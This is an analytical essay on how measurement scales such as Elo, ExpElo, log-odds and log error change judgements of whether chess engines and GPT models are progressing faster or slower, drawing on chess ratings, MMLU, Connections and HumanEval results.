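Some of Felten's readers objected that linear growth in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. The January 2017 blog survey that withdrew its claim about ImageNet had already made this point by converting each Elo rating R into the underlying "strength", 10^(R/400). On that scale the straight line becomes an exponential curve, and the survey concluded that exponential growth in computing power and data had brought exponential improvement in games. But when it discussed the Go program AlphaGo, it used plain Elo and concluded that exponential growth in hardware had brought roughly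 linear gains.

Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* with a rating he called ExpElo, which is the exponential of Elo. Both scales predict the same results, Elo from the difference between two ratings and ExpElo from their ratio. The table shows a program that gains 50 points a year against a rival that starts equal and never improves.

| Years | Elo lead | Expected score | ExpElo ratio (odds) |
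| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 3.2 |
| 8 | 400 | 91% | 10 |
| 12 | 600 | 97% | 32 |
| 16 | 800 | 99% | 100 |

Progress is slowing when measured by expected score, steady when measured by Elo, and accelerating when measured by ExpElo. The odds double about every 2.4 years, which amounts to about 5,600-fold growth over thirty years.

Felten's model of self-improving machines has the same ambiguity. If intelligence grows like T log T on one scale, exponentiating that scale gives growth faster than any ordinary exponential. The model alone therefore can't rule out an intelligence explosion.

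Even in ExpElo, where progress was exponential over time, the returns to computing power diminished. By Felten's figures, computing power doubled about every 18 months, and programs gained 75 points in that time. If the whole gain came from hardware, each doubling multiplied the odds of winning by 1.54, whereas constant returns would have doubled them. If algorithms contributed as much as hardware, each doubling of the combined input multiplied the odds by only 1.24.

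Felten defended Elo as the more natural measure. Arpad Elo had proposed it long before anyone used it to argue about AI, chess officials had adopted it, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. This shows that players find equal Elo steps convenient for ranking people, but not that a step from 3200 to 3400, which is above any human class, is as large an improvement as one from 1200 to 1400. A commenter, Sami Liedes, replied that only the ordering of players is real and any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten called this "arguably correct for chess" but considered error rates a natural measure for tasks such as image recognition.

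In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten then showed that progress that is steady in log error can look almost like a single step when measured by the value of a system's answers. Suppose an AI system's error rate falls exponentially, a right answer is worth more than a wrong one, and people use the system only once it makes fewer errors than they do. The value of its answers then stays flat until the system overtakes people, rises quickly for a short time and levels off.

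The inference from chess continued to appear after this exchange. A forum *Summary* of the paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites a 2022 finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential hardware growth brought linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. As with chess, whether the gains in the other fields count as linear depends on the scale used to measure them.

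### The limit set by perfect play

Felten also argued that progress would soon level off on both scales, because no player can play better than perfectly. Suppose a program makes a non-optimal move 1% of the time and plays fifty moves per game. It errs once every two games on average, so Felten assumed that it plays half its games perfectly. Against a perfect opponent, it would break even in those games and, at worst, lose all the others, for a score of 25%. A perfect player could therefore be rated at most about 191 Elo points higher. If the errors are independent, the program plays 61% of its games without error, and the maximum gap shrinks to about 145 points.

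Felten took the rating of perfect play to be about 3600, an estimate by Ken Regan, a computer scientist who models chess performance statistically. Stockfish was rated around 3400, and AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself, perhaps 3500. At 50 points a year, ratings could rise for only a couple more years, and Felten expected them to "flatline within a few years".

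Chess ratings certainly have an upper limit. A player who picks moves at random has about a 1 in 10^62 chance of playing a perfect game, assuming 40 turns with 35 legal moves each and only one right move per turn. By the Elo formula, perfect play is then at most about 25,000 points above random play. The evidence for a limit as low as 3600 is much weaker.

Part of that evidence was a judgement about how often strong players could draw. In *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012), Regan reasoned that if Viswanathan Anand, then world champion, could draw two games in a hundred against a perfect player, that player's rating would never exceed 3500. In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), Regan proposed that a slightly randomised version of a top program would score at least 10% to 15% against any opponent. Stockfish was then rated 3226 in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a contest between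 programs, so the formula above puts the limit on ratings at about 3530 to 3610. But Regan also described this score as drawing two or three games in twenty. A draw earns only half a point, so a program that lost the other games would score 5% to 7.5%, which puts the limit at about 3660 to 3740.

A commenter objected that two players who never err could still earn different ratings. Several moves may preserve a draw, and one player may be better than the other at choosing those most likely to provoke a mistake from an opponent.

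Regan's other method related players' ratings to the average error in their moves and extrapolated to zero error. *A Strange Horizon* (2019) applied it to more than 10 million moves by human players. A straight line put perfect play below 3300, although programs already had ratings above 3400 and some above 3500. A quadratic curve raised the estimate to about 3500. The estimate lay far beyond the range of the human data, so it depended on the shape of the fitted curve. Regan suspected that the method could no longer tell players apart above about 3100. Later notes for a University at Buffalo seminar recast the rating of perfect play as a question about how small a difference the measuring tools could detect.

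Felten's forecast also combined ratings from different pools. Regan considered TCEC ratings closer to the human scale than those of CCRL, a volunteer testing group that rated the top programs above 3400. Gaining 50 points a year, Stockfish would take seven and a half years to reach 3600 from its TCEC rating of 3226, compared with four years from 3400.

### Ratings since the forecast

Chess programs kept improving after 2018, but the measured pace varies greatly by source. The table compares the Swedish list, the gains Ben-Moshe and Genesove collected for successive Stockfish versions, the CCRL (2026) list for blitz (fast chess), and a match from a forum thread, *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026).

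| Record | Period | Gain in Elo | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish 8 to 16, reported gains without version 14 | November 2016 to June 2023 | about 395 | 60 |
| Swedish list, top program | 2017 to 2020 | 167 | 56 |
| Swedish list, top program | 2020 to 2023 | 13 | 4 |
| CCRL, Houdini 6 to Stockfish 17.1 | late 2017 to May 2026 | 272 | 32 |
| Match, Stockfish 15 against 18 | April 2022 to early 2026 | 92 | 24 |

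Only the Swedish list leveled off, at least partly because of its choice of programs. No Stockfish version after 13 led the list, and version 0.26.3 of another program, Lc0, led it in 2022 and 2023. CCRL rates a later version of Lc0 89 points below Stockfish 17.1.

The reported Stockfish gains probably overstate progress against varied opponents. They add up to about 230 points from version 9 to version 12, but on the Swedish list the same versions differ by only 71 points on the same processor. The CCRL comparison also somewhat favors Stockfish 17.1, which ran on eight processor cores while Houdini 6 ran on four. Together, the records suggest that progress in Elo slowed to around half its historical pace but did not stop.

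That slowdown is an acceleration on ExpElo. By the condition for a reversal given earlier, ExpElo keeps accelerating as long as the yearly Elo gain shrinks each year by less than 0.0058 times the square of that gain. The limit is about 14 points a year when programs are gaining 50, and about 6 when they are gaining 32. The decline from 54 to 32 over eight years was only about 3 points a year. But the Swedish list's sudden stop after 2020 is a slowdown on both scales.

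Whether programs have passed 3600 depends on the rating list. *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 3612 in February 2026. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rated it at 3829 on the Chess324 list and 4093 on the list for Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces start on shuffled squares. Stockfish 18 led another program, Dragon 3.3, by 95 points on both CCRL lists, but it led a third program, Halogen 16, by 121 points on one and 198 on the other, so even rating differences can change with the starting positions.

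Regan's claim about a minimum score is easier to test because it doesn't depend on a list's zero point. Houdini 6, which won the TCEC contest in late 2017, has a CCRL rating 272 points below Stockfish 17.1's. That gap predicts a score of about 17% for Houdini, so a top program from the time of the forecast still meets Regan's minimum of 10% to 15%. Adding 272 points to Houdini's TCEC rating of 3192 gives 3464, which is also below the proposed limit.

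Estimates of the limit have nevertheless risen. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts it at around 4000, arguing that chess is a draw and that a strong enough player can always hold one. A reader who had extrapolated the rising share of draws around 2010 favoured 3700 to 3800. Friedel's argument supports a limit, but Friedel does not calculate its value, and the best programs already exceed 4000 on CCRL's Fischer Random list.

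### Draws and unbalanced openings

Draws shrink rating gains, even for a program that never loses. If 80% of games are drawn, a program that wins the rest scores 60%, which corresponds to a lead of only 70 rating points. AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, a lead of about 100 points.

Draws have also become more common. Posts in the forum thread *CCRL draw percentage?* give draw rates of 48% to 60% for leading programs of 2015 and early 2016. In CCRL's May 2026 blitz list, the top ten programs drew 75% to 90% of their games. The opponents and playing conditions may differ, but the increase is consistent with stronger programs making fewer losing mistakes. With more draws, the same ratio of wins to losses now earns fewer Elo points.

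The match between Stockfish 15 and Stockfish 18 shows how much the treatment of draws affects the rating gap. The older version won 142 games, drew 1,942 and lost 916. Its score of 37.1% puts it 92 Elo points behind. Counting only decisive games, the newer version won by more than six to one, which would be a lead of 324 points. Over nearly four years, the gain is about 24 points a year with draws included and 85 without them. The higher figure doesn't contradict the slowdown, because the historical pace of 50 points a year included draws.

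Some testers prefer ratings that ignore draws, which they call WILO. In the thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, one of them argues that Elo gains shrink when programs have more time to think, and that WILO avoids this. But WILO would make AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish infinite, because AlphaZero lost no games. The percentage of games won is an even worse measure. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) points out that this percentage can fall as draws become more common, even if the balance between the two sides barely changes.

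Testers can also reduce draws by starting games from unbalanced openings, positions in which one side is close to winning. The two programs play each position twice, switching sides, so a stronger program can win with the better side and draw with the worse one. The same forum tester suggests doubling the Elo gains from such games to estimate WILO. Rating gains from these games reflect skill at converting and defending difficult positions, and may be larger than the same programs would show from the normal starting position.

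The ratio of game pairs won to pairs lost doesn't correspond to a single Elo gain either, because it leaves out tied pairs. Stockfish's developers reported that version 14 won four times as many pairs as it lost against version 13. Assuming each won pair consists of a win and a draw, this ratio would mean a gain of about 42 Elo points if 60% of all pairs were tied, and about 85 if only 20% were.

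## GPT models on the MMLU knowledge test

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Students collected the 15,908 questions from free online sources, such as practice material for the US medical licensing exam (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). About 14,000 of the questions form the test itself. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. The designers estimated that experts answering in their own fields would score about 90%.

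When the test appeared, most language models scored about as well as random guessing. The three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 25% or 26%, and the largest scored 43.9%. Less than three years later, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) presented the model's lead on MMLU as one of its main results.

MMLU tests knowledge more than reasoning. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, applied item response theory to the answers of 1,000 openly available models. They found that about 78% of the questions fall outside science, technology and mathematics, and concluded that the total score mainly reflects recall of facts. They also estimated a correlation of 0.965 between knowledge and reasoning, which makes the two hard to separate in practice. But a model can still be stronger in one than the other. In OpenAI's public results table, *simple-evals*,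 the small model o3-mini scores 85.9% on MMLU, slightly below the older GPT-4 Turbo at 86.7%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, o3-mini scores 74.9% and GPT-4 Turbo scores 49.3%.

### The April 2024 plot

In April 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used MMLU to argue that progress was slowing, in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. The business professor Ethan Mollick had written that language models' capabilities were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus pointed out that the study behind that claim actually measured how fast the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance was falling.

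OpenAI had just published a chart that compared the new GPT-4 Turbo only with other recent models. Marcus wanted a longer history and plotted MMLU accuracy for GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Accuracy jumped from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, but barely rose over the next 13 months. Marcus called this "tentative evidence for the hypothesis of diminishing returns".

In the same post, Marcus raised the objection that scores near the top of a test have little room to rise, which statisticians call restriction of range. He guessed that the practical ceiling might be 95%, because benchmarks are imperfect. A perfect score might be suspicious, since the model could have memorised the answers. But his "gut sense" was that models had not yet reached the real ceiling and that the slowdown was genuine.

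One of Marcus's readers proposed using odds instead. A score of 54%, roughly GPT-3's in the plot, gives odds of 1.17. A score of 85% gives 5.7, 87% gives 6.7, and 93% would give 13.3. The reader therefore considered 93% about twice as good as 87%. Another reader had similarly been thinking of error rates, which can keep halving forever.

The reader compared odds by their ratios, which amounts to measuring differences in log-odds. GPT-4's odds were 4.8 times GPT-3's, but GPT-4 Turbo's were only 1.2 times GPT-4's. The past year's progress therefore still looked small on this scale, and the reader called it "only a silght further improvement". On the same scale, though, a gain of six more points could count as large.

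Someone else defended the plot by arguing that a model's score should rise with its capability, even if not in proportion. But that makes the score only an ordinal scale, which can't show whether progress is slowing. Another objection was to the use of GPT-4 Turbo. The name "Turbo" suggested a faster version of GPT-4 rather than a new generation, so a small gain from it was weak evidence of how much GPT-5 would improve.

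### The pace per month

A year later, in April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. It scored 93%, the figure the reader had used as a hypothetical.

The table converts the scores into monthly rates, using the reader's rounded figures and the release dates. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are 34 months apart, as in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, which defends GPT-5 against similar claims of a slowdown. The second row uses GPT-3's other published score, 44%.

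| Period | Scores | Months | Points | Log error | Log-odds | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 54% to 85% | 34 | 0.91 | 0.033 | 0.046 | 0.13 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4, lower GPT-3 score | 44% to 85% | 34 | 1.21 | 0.039 | 0.058 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo | 85% to 87% | 13 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 Turbo to o3 | 87% to 93% | 12 | 0.50 | 0.052 | 0.057 | 0.55 |
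| GPT-4 to o3 | 85% to 93% | 25 | 0.32 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.30 |

Progress was slow on every scale during the 13 months that Marcus complained about. In log-odds, the pace fell to little more than a quarter of its earlier level. With a 95% ceiling, the pace in log-odds still falls, from 0.055 to 0.019. For progress to have been steady in log-odds with a perfect answer key, GPT-4 would have had to score about 80.5% in March 2023, well below anything OpenAI reported.

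With GPT-4's official score of 86.4%, progress over those months looks even slower, with a total gain of 0.3 points. But OpenAI obtained that score using prompts with five example questions, whereas it tested its later models without examples and asked them to reason step by step. OpenAI warns alongside its table that results are sensitive to prompting. Three successive versions of GPT-4 Turbo, all tested in the newer way, scored 84.7% in November 2023, 85.4% in January 2024 and 86.7% in April 2024. They gained about 0.03 a month in log-odds, faster than the table's 0.013 but still slower than the pace before GPT-4.

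In the year from GPT-4 Turbo to o3, MMLU scores rose a little over half as fast in points as they had between GPT-3 and GPT-4. But in log-odds they rose faster, at 0.057 a month compared with 0.046, and the difference is even larger in log error.

Reasoning models account for much of this. GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model without reasoning, scored 90.8% in February 2025. From GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5, log-odds rose by about 0.04 a month, slightly less than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Sampling error on a test of this length is about 0.2 or 0.3 points, too small to matter here, but scores for different versions of the same model can vary by much more. GPT-4o scored 87.2% in its May 2024 version, 88.7% in August and 85.7% in November.

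### Why GPT-3 has two scores

The log-odds reversal disappears if GPT-3's score is 44% instead of 54%. The pace before GPT-4 is then 0.058 a month, slightly above the 0.057 in the year before o3. In log error, the year before o3 is still faster, at 0.052 a month compared with 0.039 before GPT-4.

The original MMLU paper reports 43.9% for GPT-3 when the prompt contained up to five example questions with answers, and 37.7% without examples. Hendrycks and colleagues' leaderboard for the test also lists 53.9% for a fine-tuned (further trained) version of GPT-3. Someone looking for GPT-3's best result would find 53.9% there, while articles that compare GPT generations usually quote 43.9%.

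The lower score is the better match for GPT-4, because OpenAI also tested GPT-4 with five examples and no extra training for the test. For comparison with o3, which had no examples, GPT-3's score without examples, 37.7%, might be fairer. Using that score would raise the pace before GPT-4 to 0.066 a month in log-odds. But GPT-3 wasn't trained to follow instructions and needed examples to indicate what kind of answer to give, so some of the difference between its scores with and without examples reflects the test's format rather than the model's knowledge.

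The starting point also matters because GPT-3 and GPT-4 were nearly three years apart, and an average over that period hides how uneven progress was. The leaderboard of Hendrycks and colleagues lists Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from March 2022, at 67.5%. If GPT-4's score is taken as 85%, the best scores rose by about 1.5 points a month in the year from Chinchilla to GPT-4, or 0.084 in log-odds and 0.064 in log error. Progress on all three scales was faster than in the year before o3, which was faster only in plain odds. The apparent acceleration in log-odds therefore comes from comparing a year of fast progress with the average of an uneven three-year period, as well as from the higher GPT-3 score.

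### From GPT-4 to o3 with a lower ceiling

The slow 13 months and the faster year together make up the 25 months from GPT-4 to o3. Over this period, progress was slower than before GPT-4 when measured in points or log-odds. It accelerated in plain odds, and in log error it was nearly steady if GPT-3 scored 54%, with the pace falling from 0.033 to 0.030.

As a caveat to the slowdown, Marcus guessed that scores have a ceiling of 95%. With that ceiling, GPT-4's 85% leaves ten points of avoidable error and o3's 93% leaves only two. Progress in log-odds then accelerates instead of slowing, from a pace of 0.055 before GPT-4 to 0.068 afterwards. The acceleration appears only when o3's score is included.

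Correcting for guessing works against this, because it enlarges the early gains the most. If GPT-3 scored 54%, correcting only for a 25% chance level raises the ratio of GPT-4's odds to GPT-3's from 4.8 to 6.3. If GPT-3 scored 44%, just 19 points above chance, GPT-4's gain looks even larger. The correction has little effect at higher scores, where the ratio between the odds at 93% and 87% rises only from 1.99 to 2.04.

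The next table shows gains per month, combining this correction with several ceilings. The chance level does not affect the log-error rows.

| Scale and ceiling | GPT-3 at 54% to GPT-4 | GPT-3 at 44% to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds, 100% | 0.054 | 0.073 | 0.035 |
| Log-odds, 97% | 0.059 | 0.078 | 0.049 |
| Log-odds, 95% | 0.063 | 0.082 | 0.069 |
| Log-odds, 93.5% | 0.067 | 0.086 | 0.118 |
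| Log error, 100% | 0.033 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| Log error, 97% | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Log error, 95% | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.064 |
| Log error, 93.5% | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.113 |

At a ceiling of 95%, log-odds show a slight acceleration with the higher GPT-3 score and a slowdown with the lower one. Log error shows an acceleration with both. The log-odds result also depends on GPT-4's score. With the official score of 86.4%, log-odds at the same ceiling show a slowdown even when GPT-3's score is 54%, though log error still shows an acceleration.

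### How many answers are wrong

The lowest ceiling in the table comes from *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. For the paper, 14 experts examined 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects. They looked for the original source where they could and judged whether the question was clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key agreed. The estimate weights each subject by its size.

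The error rate varies widely between subjects. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, and the answer key was wrong for a third of the sample. GPT-4 Turbo's virology score rose from 60% to 93% when Gema and colleagues counted only sound questions. They found no errors in nine subjects.

If a perfect model failed every faulty question, the ceiling would be 93.5%. With that ceiling, the scores from GPT-4 to o3 show an acceleration on both logarithmic scales, whichever GPT-3 score is used. But o3's 93% would be only half a point below the ceiling, and sampling alone makes the estimated ceiling uncertain by about half a point. Much of that uncertainty comes from professional law, the largest subject, with 1,534 questions. It contributes almost 2 of the 6.49 points deducted for faulty questions, based on 18 faulty questions in a sample of 100. OpenAI also lists 93.3% for o3 when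 it spends more effort on each question. Using that score would cut the remaining avoidable errors by more than half, although it is only 0.3 points higher.

Many faulty questions are still answerable, so 93.5% is probably too low a ceiling. Of all the questions, 1.42% have a wrong answer key, 0.62% have no correct option, 1.54% have more than one, and 2.91% have unclear questions or options, which together make up the 6.49%. A perfect model would lose about 2.7 points on the first three groups if it failed every question with a wrong key, guessed when no option was right, and matched the key half the time when several were. It might lose nothing on the unclear questions, or up to 2.2 points if it had to guess at all of them. These assumptions put the ceiling between about 95% and 97%, with Marcus's guess at the lower end.

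Models can also exceed such a ceiling by learning the mistakes, as programs did with ImageNet's labels. In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorised the published answers during training. In general, though, faulty questions lower scores. Paquin and Jain found that the flagged questions, about 6% of those they could match, were much harder for models than the others.

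If the ceiling is 95% to 97% and GPT-3's score is the more comparable 44%, progress after GPT-4 slowed in log-odds but was steady or faster in log error. Changing GPT-4's score or the ceiling by a point or two alters both results, so neither is secure enough to settle the argument. MMLU is informative about the years when models climbed from chance to GPT-4's level and the quiet year that followed, but less informative about later progress. Epoch AI notes that MMLU and similar tests were already saturated when GPT-5 came out.

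### A second test without a ceiling

Marcus foresaw part of this difficulty and looked for a test on which models scored far below the maximum. A reader on social media suggested Connections, a daily New York Times puzzle in which players sort sixteen words into four groups of four related words. Marcus estimated that bright people score more than 90%.

The scores came from Lech Mazur, who maintains the benchmark *nyt-connections*. In Mazur's first published results, on 267 puzzles, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4.2%, Claude 3 Opus 27.3% and GPT-4 Turbo 31.0%. Marcus's plot of Mazur's data again showed a large gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 and a modest one from GPT-4 to two versions of GPT-4 Turbo.

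This was better evidence of a slowdown than the MMLU plot because all the scores were below 50%, where switching to log-odds cannot reverse a slowdown. A separate group at New York University also found the puzzles hard for the models of the time. According to NYU's *AI produces Connections puzzles that rival human-created ones*, GPT-4 was the best model tested and solved about 29% of the puzzles.

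The scores stayed flat for a few more months. On a larger set of 436 puzzles, Mazur reports 28.3% for GPT-4 Turbo, 26.5% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 27.9% for the November version. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024 and scored 87.1%. Its successor, o1, scored 90.7%. The gain from GPT-4 Turbo to o1-preview took five months and was larger than the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo, both in percentage points (59 against 27) and in log-odds (2.8 against 2.3).

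The plateau on Connections was real on all of these scales, and it ended within half a year of the post. No choice of scale would have prevented the mistake of extrapolating it, because the scores before September 2024 contained no sign of the jump.

Leaked answers don't seem to explain the jump. Using a harder version of the benchmark, Mazur scored models separately on the newest 100 puzzles, whose solutions were least likely to be in the training data. On these puzzles, o1 scored 70.2%, compared with 70.8% on the full set. GPT-4o's August version dropped from 17.8% on the full set to 12.0%, but Mazur warns that such drops may mean only that the early puzzles were easier.

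The scoring method also affects how advanced the models appear. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Finds NYT Connections Game Defeats Best AI Models* (2024) reported in November that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the study, fully solved only 18% of more than 400 games. On Mazur's benchmark, which gives partial credit, a version of the same model scored 25.9%. More importantly, the study did not include o1-preview, which had been available for two months, so the headline was already out of date when it appeared.

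People play by easier rules than the benchmark's because they can make several mistakes and get feedback after each guess. When Mazur tested models under the same rules as people, o1 solved 98.9% of the puzzles. The average New York Times player solved about 71% between December 2024 and February 2025, and the best players solved all of them.

By then, top scores on Connections were also close to the maximum. In February 2025 Mazur responded by adding new puzzles and putting up to four misleading words in each puzzle. Under the old rules, a model that worked out three groups could get the fourth by elimination. The change lowered o1's score from 90.7% to 70.8% and that of GPT-4o's November version from 27.9% to 18.7%.

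These two models provide a small test of log-odds as a scale, because both played two nearly identical versions of the game. If making the puzzles harder subtracted the same amount from every model's log-odds, the gap between the two would have stayed the same, but it shrank from 3.2 to 2.4. In points, the gap shrank proportionally less, from 63 to 52. The harder version therefore makes the arrival of reasoning models look somewhat less dramatic on both scales.

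### A forecast of GPT-4's score

The choice of scale also affects how people judge forecasts. In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, a forecaster predicted that it would score 79.4% on MMLU. The forecaster estimated how much computing power and data OpenAI had used, used these estimates to work out how well the model would predict text, and converted that into an MMLU score based on earlier models' results.

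GPT-4 scored 86.4%, about 9% higher than the forecast of 79.4%. The forecaster considered the prediction fairly accurate. A commenter objected that the forecast implied an error rate of 20.6%, while GPT-4's was 13.6%. The forecaster had therefore expected about 50% more errors than GPT-4 made.

GPT-4's gain over GPT-3's score of 43.9% exceeded the forecast gain by 20% when measured in percentage points, 31% in log-odds and 41% in log error. The forecast was too low on all three scales, and only the size of the error differs.

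An earlier forecast was too low by a similar factor in percentage points and in log-odds, because the scores were closer to 50%. In a mid-2021 contest, experienced forecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. The actual gain was 1.8 times the predicted gain in percentage points and 1.9 times in log-odds.

The forecaster and the commenter never agreed on the GPT-4 case. The forecaster argued that the difference between 91% and 99% is small because students with either score get an A. The commenter replied that if 99% of flights landed safely, dozens of planes would crash every hour, whereas at 99.99999% there would be about one crash a year. The difference in points may be the right comparison for student grades, but for airline safety it is the ratio of the error rates.

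## GPT-5 and the comparison with earlier generations

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, and many commentators took it as a sign that progress was stalling. Marcus, in *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, called it "just the latest incremental advance", but people had widely seen GPT-3 and GPT-4 as radical advances. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, argued that developers were gaining less and less from training bigger models on more text. In his account, they had turned to refining models after this initial training, which raised benchmark scores but no longer brought large leaps in usefulness.

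Part of the disappointment came from comparing GPT-5 with models that were only months old. On an index by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, GPT-5 scored 68, while OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 each scored 67, according to Towards AI's *TAI #165*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that much of the improvement since GPT-4 had already come with o1 and o3. New models also had closer rivals than before. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for about a year after its release, but no later model has led for much more than three months.

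GPT-5 was also a poor test of whether larger models still bring large gains. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes Rohan Pandey, who worked on the model, as saying that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly 100 times the pretraining compute of its predecessor, but GPT-5 did not. Epoch AI (2025) reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

*New Scientist* ran the headline "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down". The reporter, Alex Wilkins, wrote that on many benchmarks GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks, Wilkins named two, MMLU and the coding test HumanEval.

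Obsolete replied that neither test had room for another jump of the same size. GPT-4 had gained 42 points on MMLU and 67 on HumanEval, which left at most 14 and 33 points for GPT-5. Even perfect scores would have counted as a slowdown, so point gains on these two tests can't show whether progress slowed.

### HumanEval in log error

HumanEval is a set of 164 Python programming problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The model writes a function to match each problem's description, and the tester runs the code to check whether it gives the right results. Wilkins's figures were 0% for GPT-3, 67% for GPT-4 and 93.4% for GPT-5, or roughly 164, 54 and 11 failed problems.

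| Scale | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points | 67 | 26 |
| Log error | 1.11 | 1.61 |
| Odds | 2.0 | 12.1 |

Progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was slower than from GPT-3 to GPT-4 when measured in points, but faster when measured in log error. GPT-4 failed a third as many problems as GPT-3, and GPT-5 failed a fifth as many as GPT-4. The acceleration in log error is larger per month, because the gap between releases was five months shorter for GPT-5 than for GPT-4. Log error fell by 0.033 a month between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and by 0.055 a month between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

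The two gains in log error would have been equal if GPT-5 had failed only about seven more problems, 18 instead of 11, for a score of 89.1%. If the problems are a random sample of possible programming problems, the difference of 0.50 between the two gains has a sampling error of up to 0.37.

The choice of published score matters as well. Codesota's *GPT-5*, a page on a website that collects benchmark results, lists 95.1% for GPT-5 on HumanEval. That would raise the second gain from 1.61 to 1.91, although it amounts to only about three more solved problems. HumanEval is also probably saturated. Epoch AI cites 99% for o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model released before GPT-5. Taken at face value, and compared with the GPT-5 score that gives the 1.61 gain, this would put o4-mini further ahead of GPT-5 in log error than GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4.

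Some of the differences may come from how people ran the tests. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) points out that prompts, tools and grading can change between generations, and that models may have been trained on a benchmark's problems. HumanEval's problems had been public for four years when GPT-5 came out, so any such exposure could inflate the later gains.

GPT-5 made far fewer errors than GPT-4 on the short programming problems in HumanEval. Whether this was a larger improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 depends on the scale, because GPT-3 scored zero, which corresponds to a finite value in log error but negative infinity in log-odds.

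### A score of zero

On a log-error scale, a score of 0% has a value of zero. A model that narrowly fails every problem gets the same value as one that can't write a line of code, so any progress GPT-3's successors made before solving their first problem isn't measured. This makes the gain to GPT-4 look smaller than it may have been, and the later gain larger by comparison.

Log-odds have the opposite problem, because the gain from GPT-3's score of zero to GPT-4's score is infinite and makes any later gain look negligible. Replacing the zero with a small positive score avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on the score chosen. The next table shows several choices. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.94 in every case.

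| Score used for GPT-3 | Gain in log-odds, GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 7.6 |
| 0.3% (half a problem) | 6.5 |
| 1% | 5.3 |
| 1.8% | 4.7 |

The first gain is certainly larger than the second, but the ratio ranges from 2.4 to 3.9 depending on GPT-3's true success rate, which nobody measured. The two gains would be equal only if that rate were about 22.5%. GPT-3 failed all 164 problems, and a model with a true success rate of just 1.8% would have only a 5% chance of doing so. Using o4-mini's 99% instead of GPT-5's score raises the second gain to 3.9, which is still smaller than any gain in the table.

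HumanEval shows a slowdown in log-odds and an acceleration in log error, and no reasonable replacement for GPT-3's score of 0% makes the two scales agree. They differ because log error gives almost no weight to an improvement from 0% to 1%, while log-odds can give it more weight than all later improvements combined. An easier test, on which GPT-3 scored above zero, would narrow the disagreement, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then be even closer to the maximum.

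### Tests that the previous model found hard

By September 2025 Epoch AI had published a comparison of each generation on tests that were prominent at the time and that the previous generation had struggled with, rather than rescaling the scores on one test. It concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-5 had both been major leaps.

For GPT-5, the tests included GPQA Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level GPQA science questions; MATH Level 5, the hardest questions from a collection of mathematics problems; and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of problems in the style of an American school mathematics contest. The table illustrates the approach with MMLU and HumanEval scores for the earlier leap and scores from Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Jun 2023)* and *GPT-5* for the later one.

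| Leap | Test | Older model | Newer model | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | MMLU | 44% | 86% | 42 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | HumanEval | 0% | 67% | 67 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | GPQA Diamond | 31% | 86% | 55 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Mock AIME | 1% | 91% | 90 |

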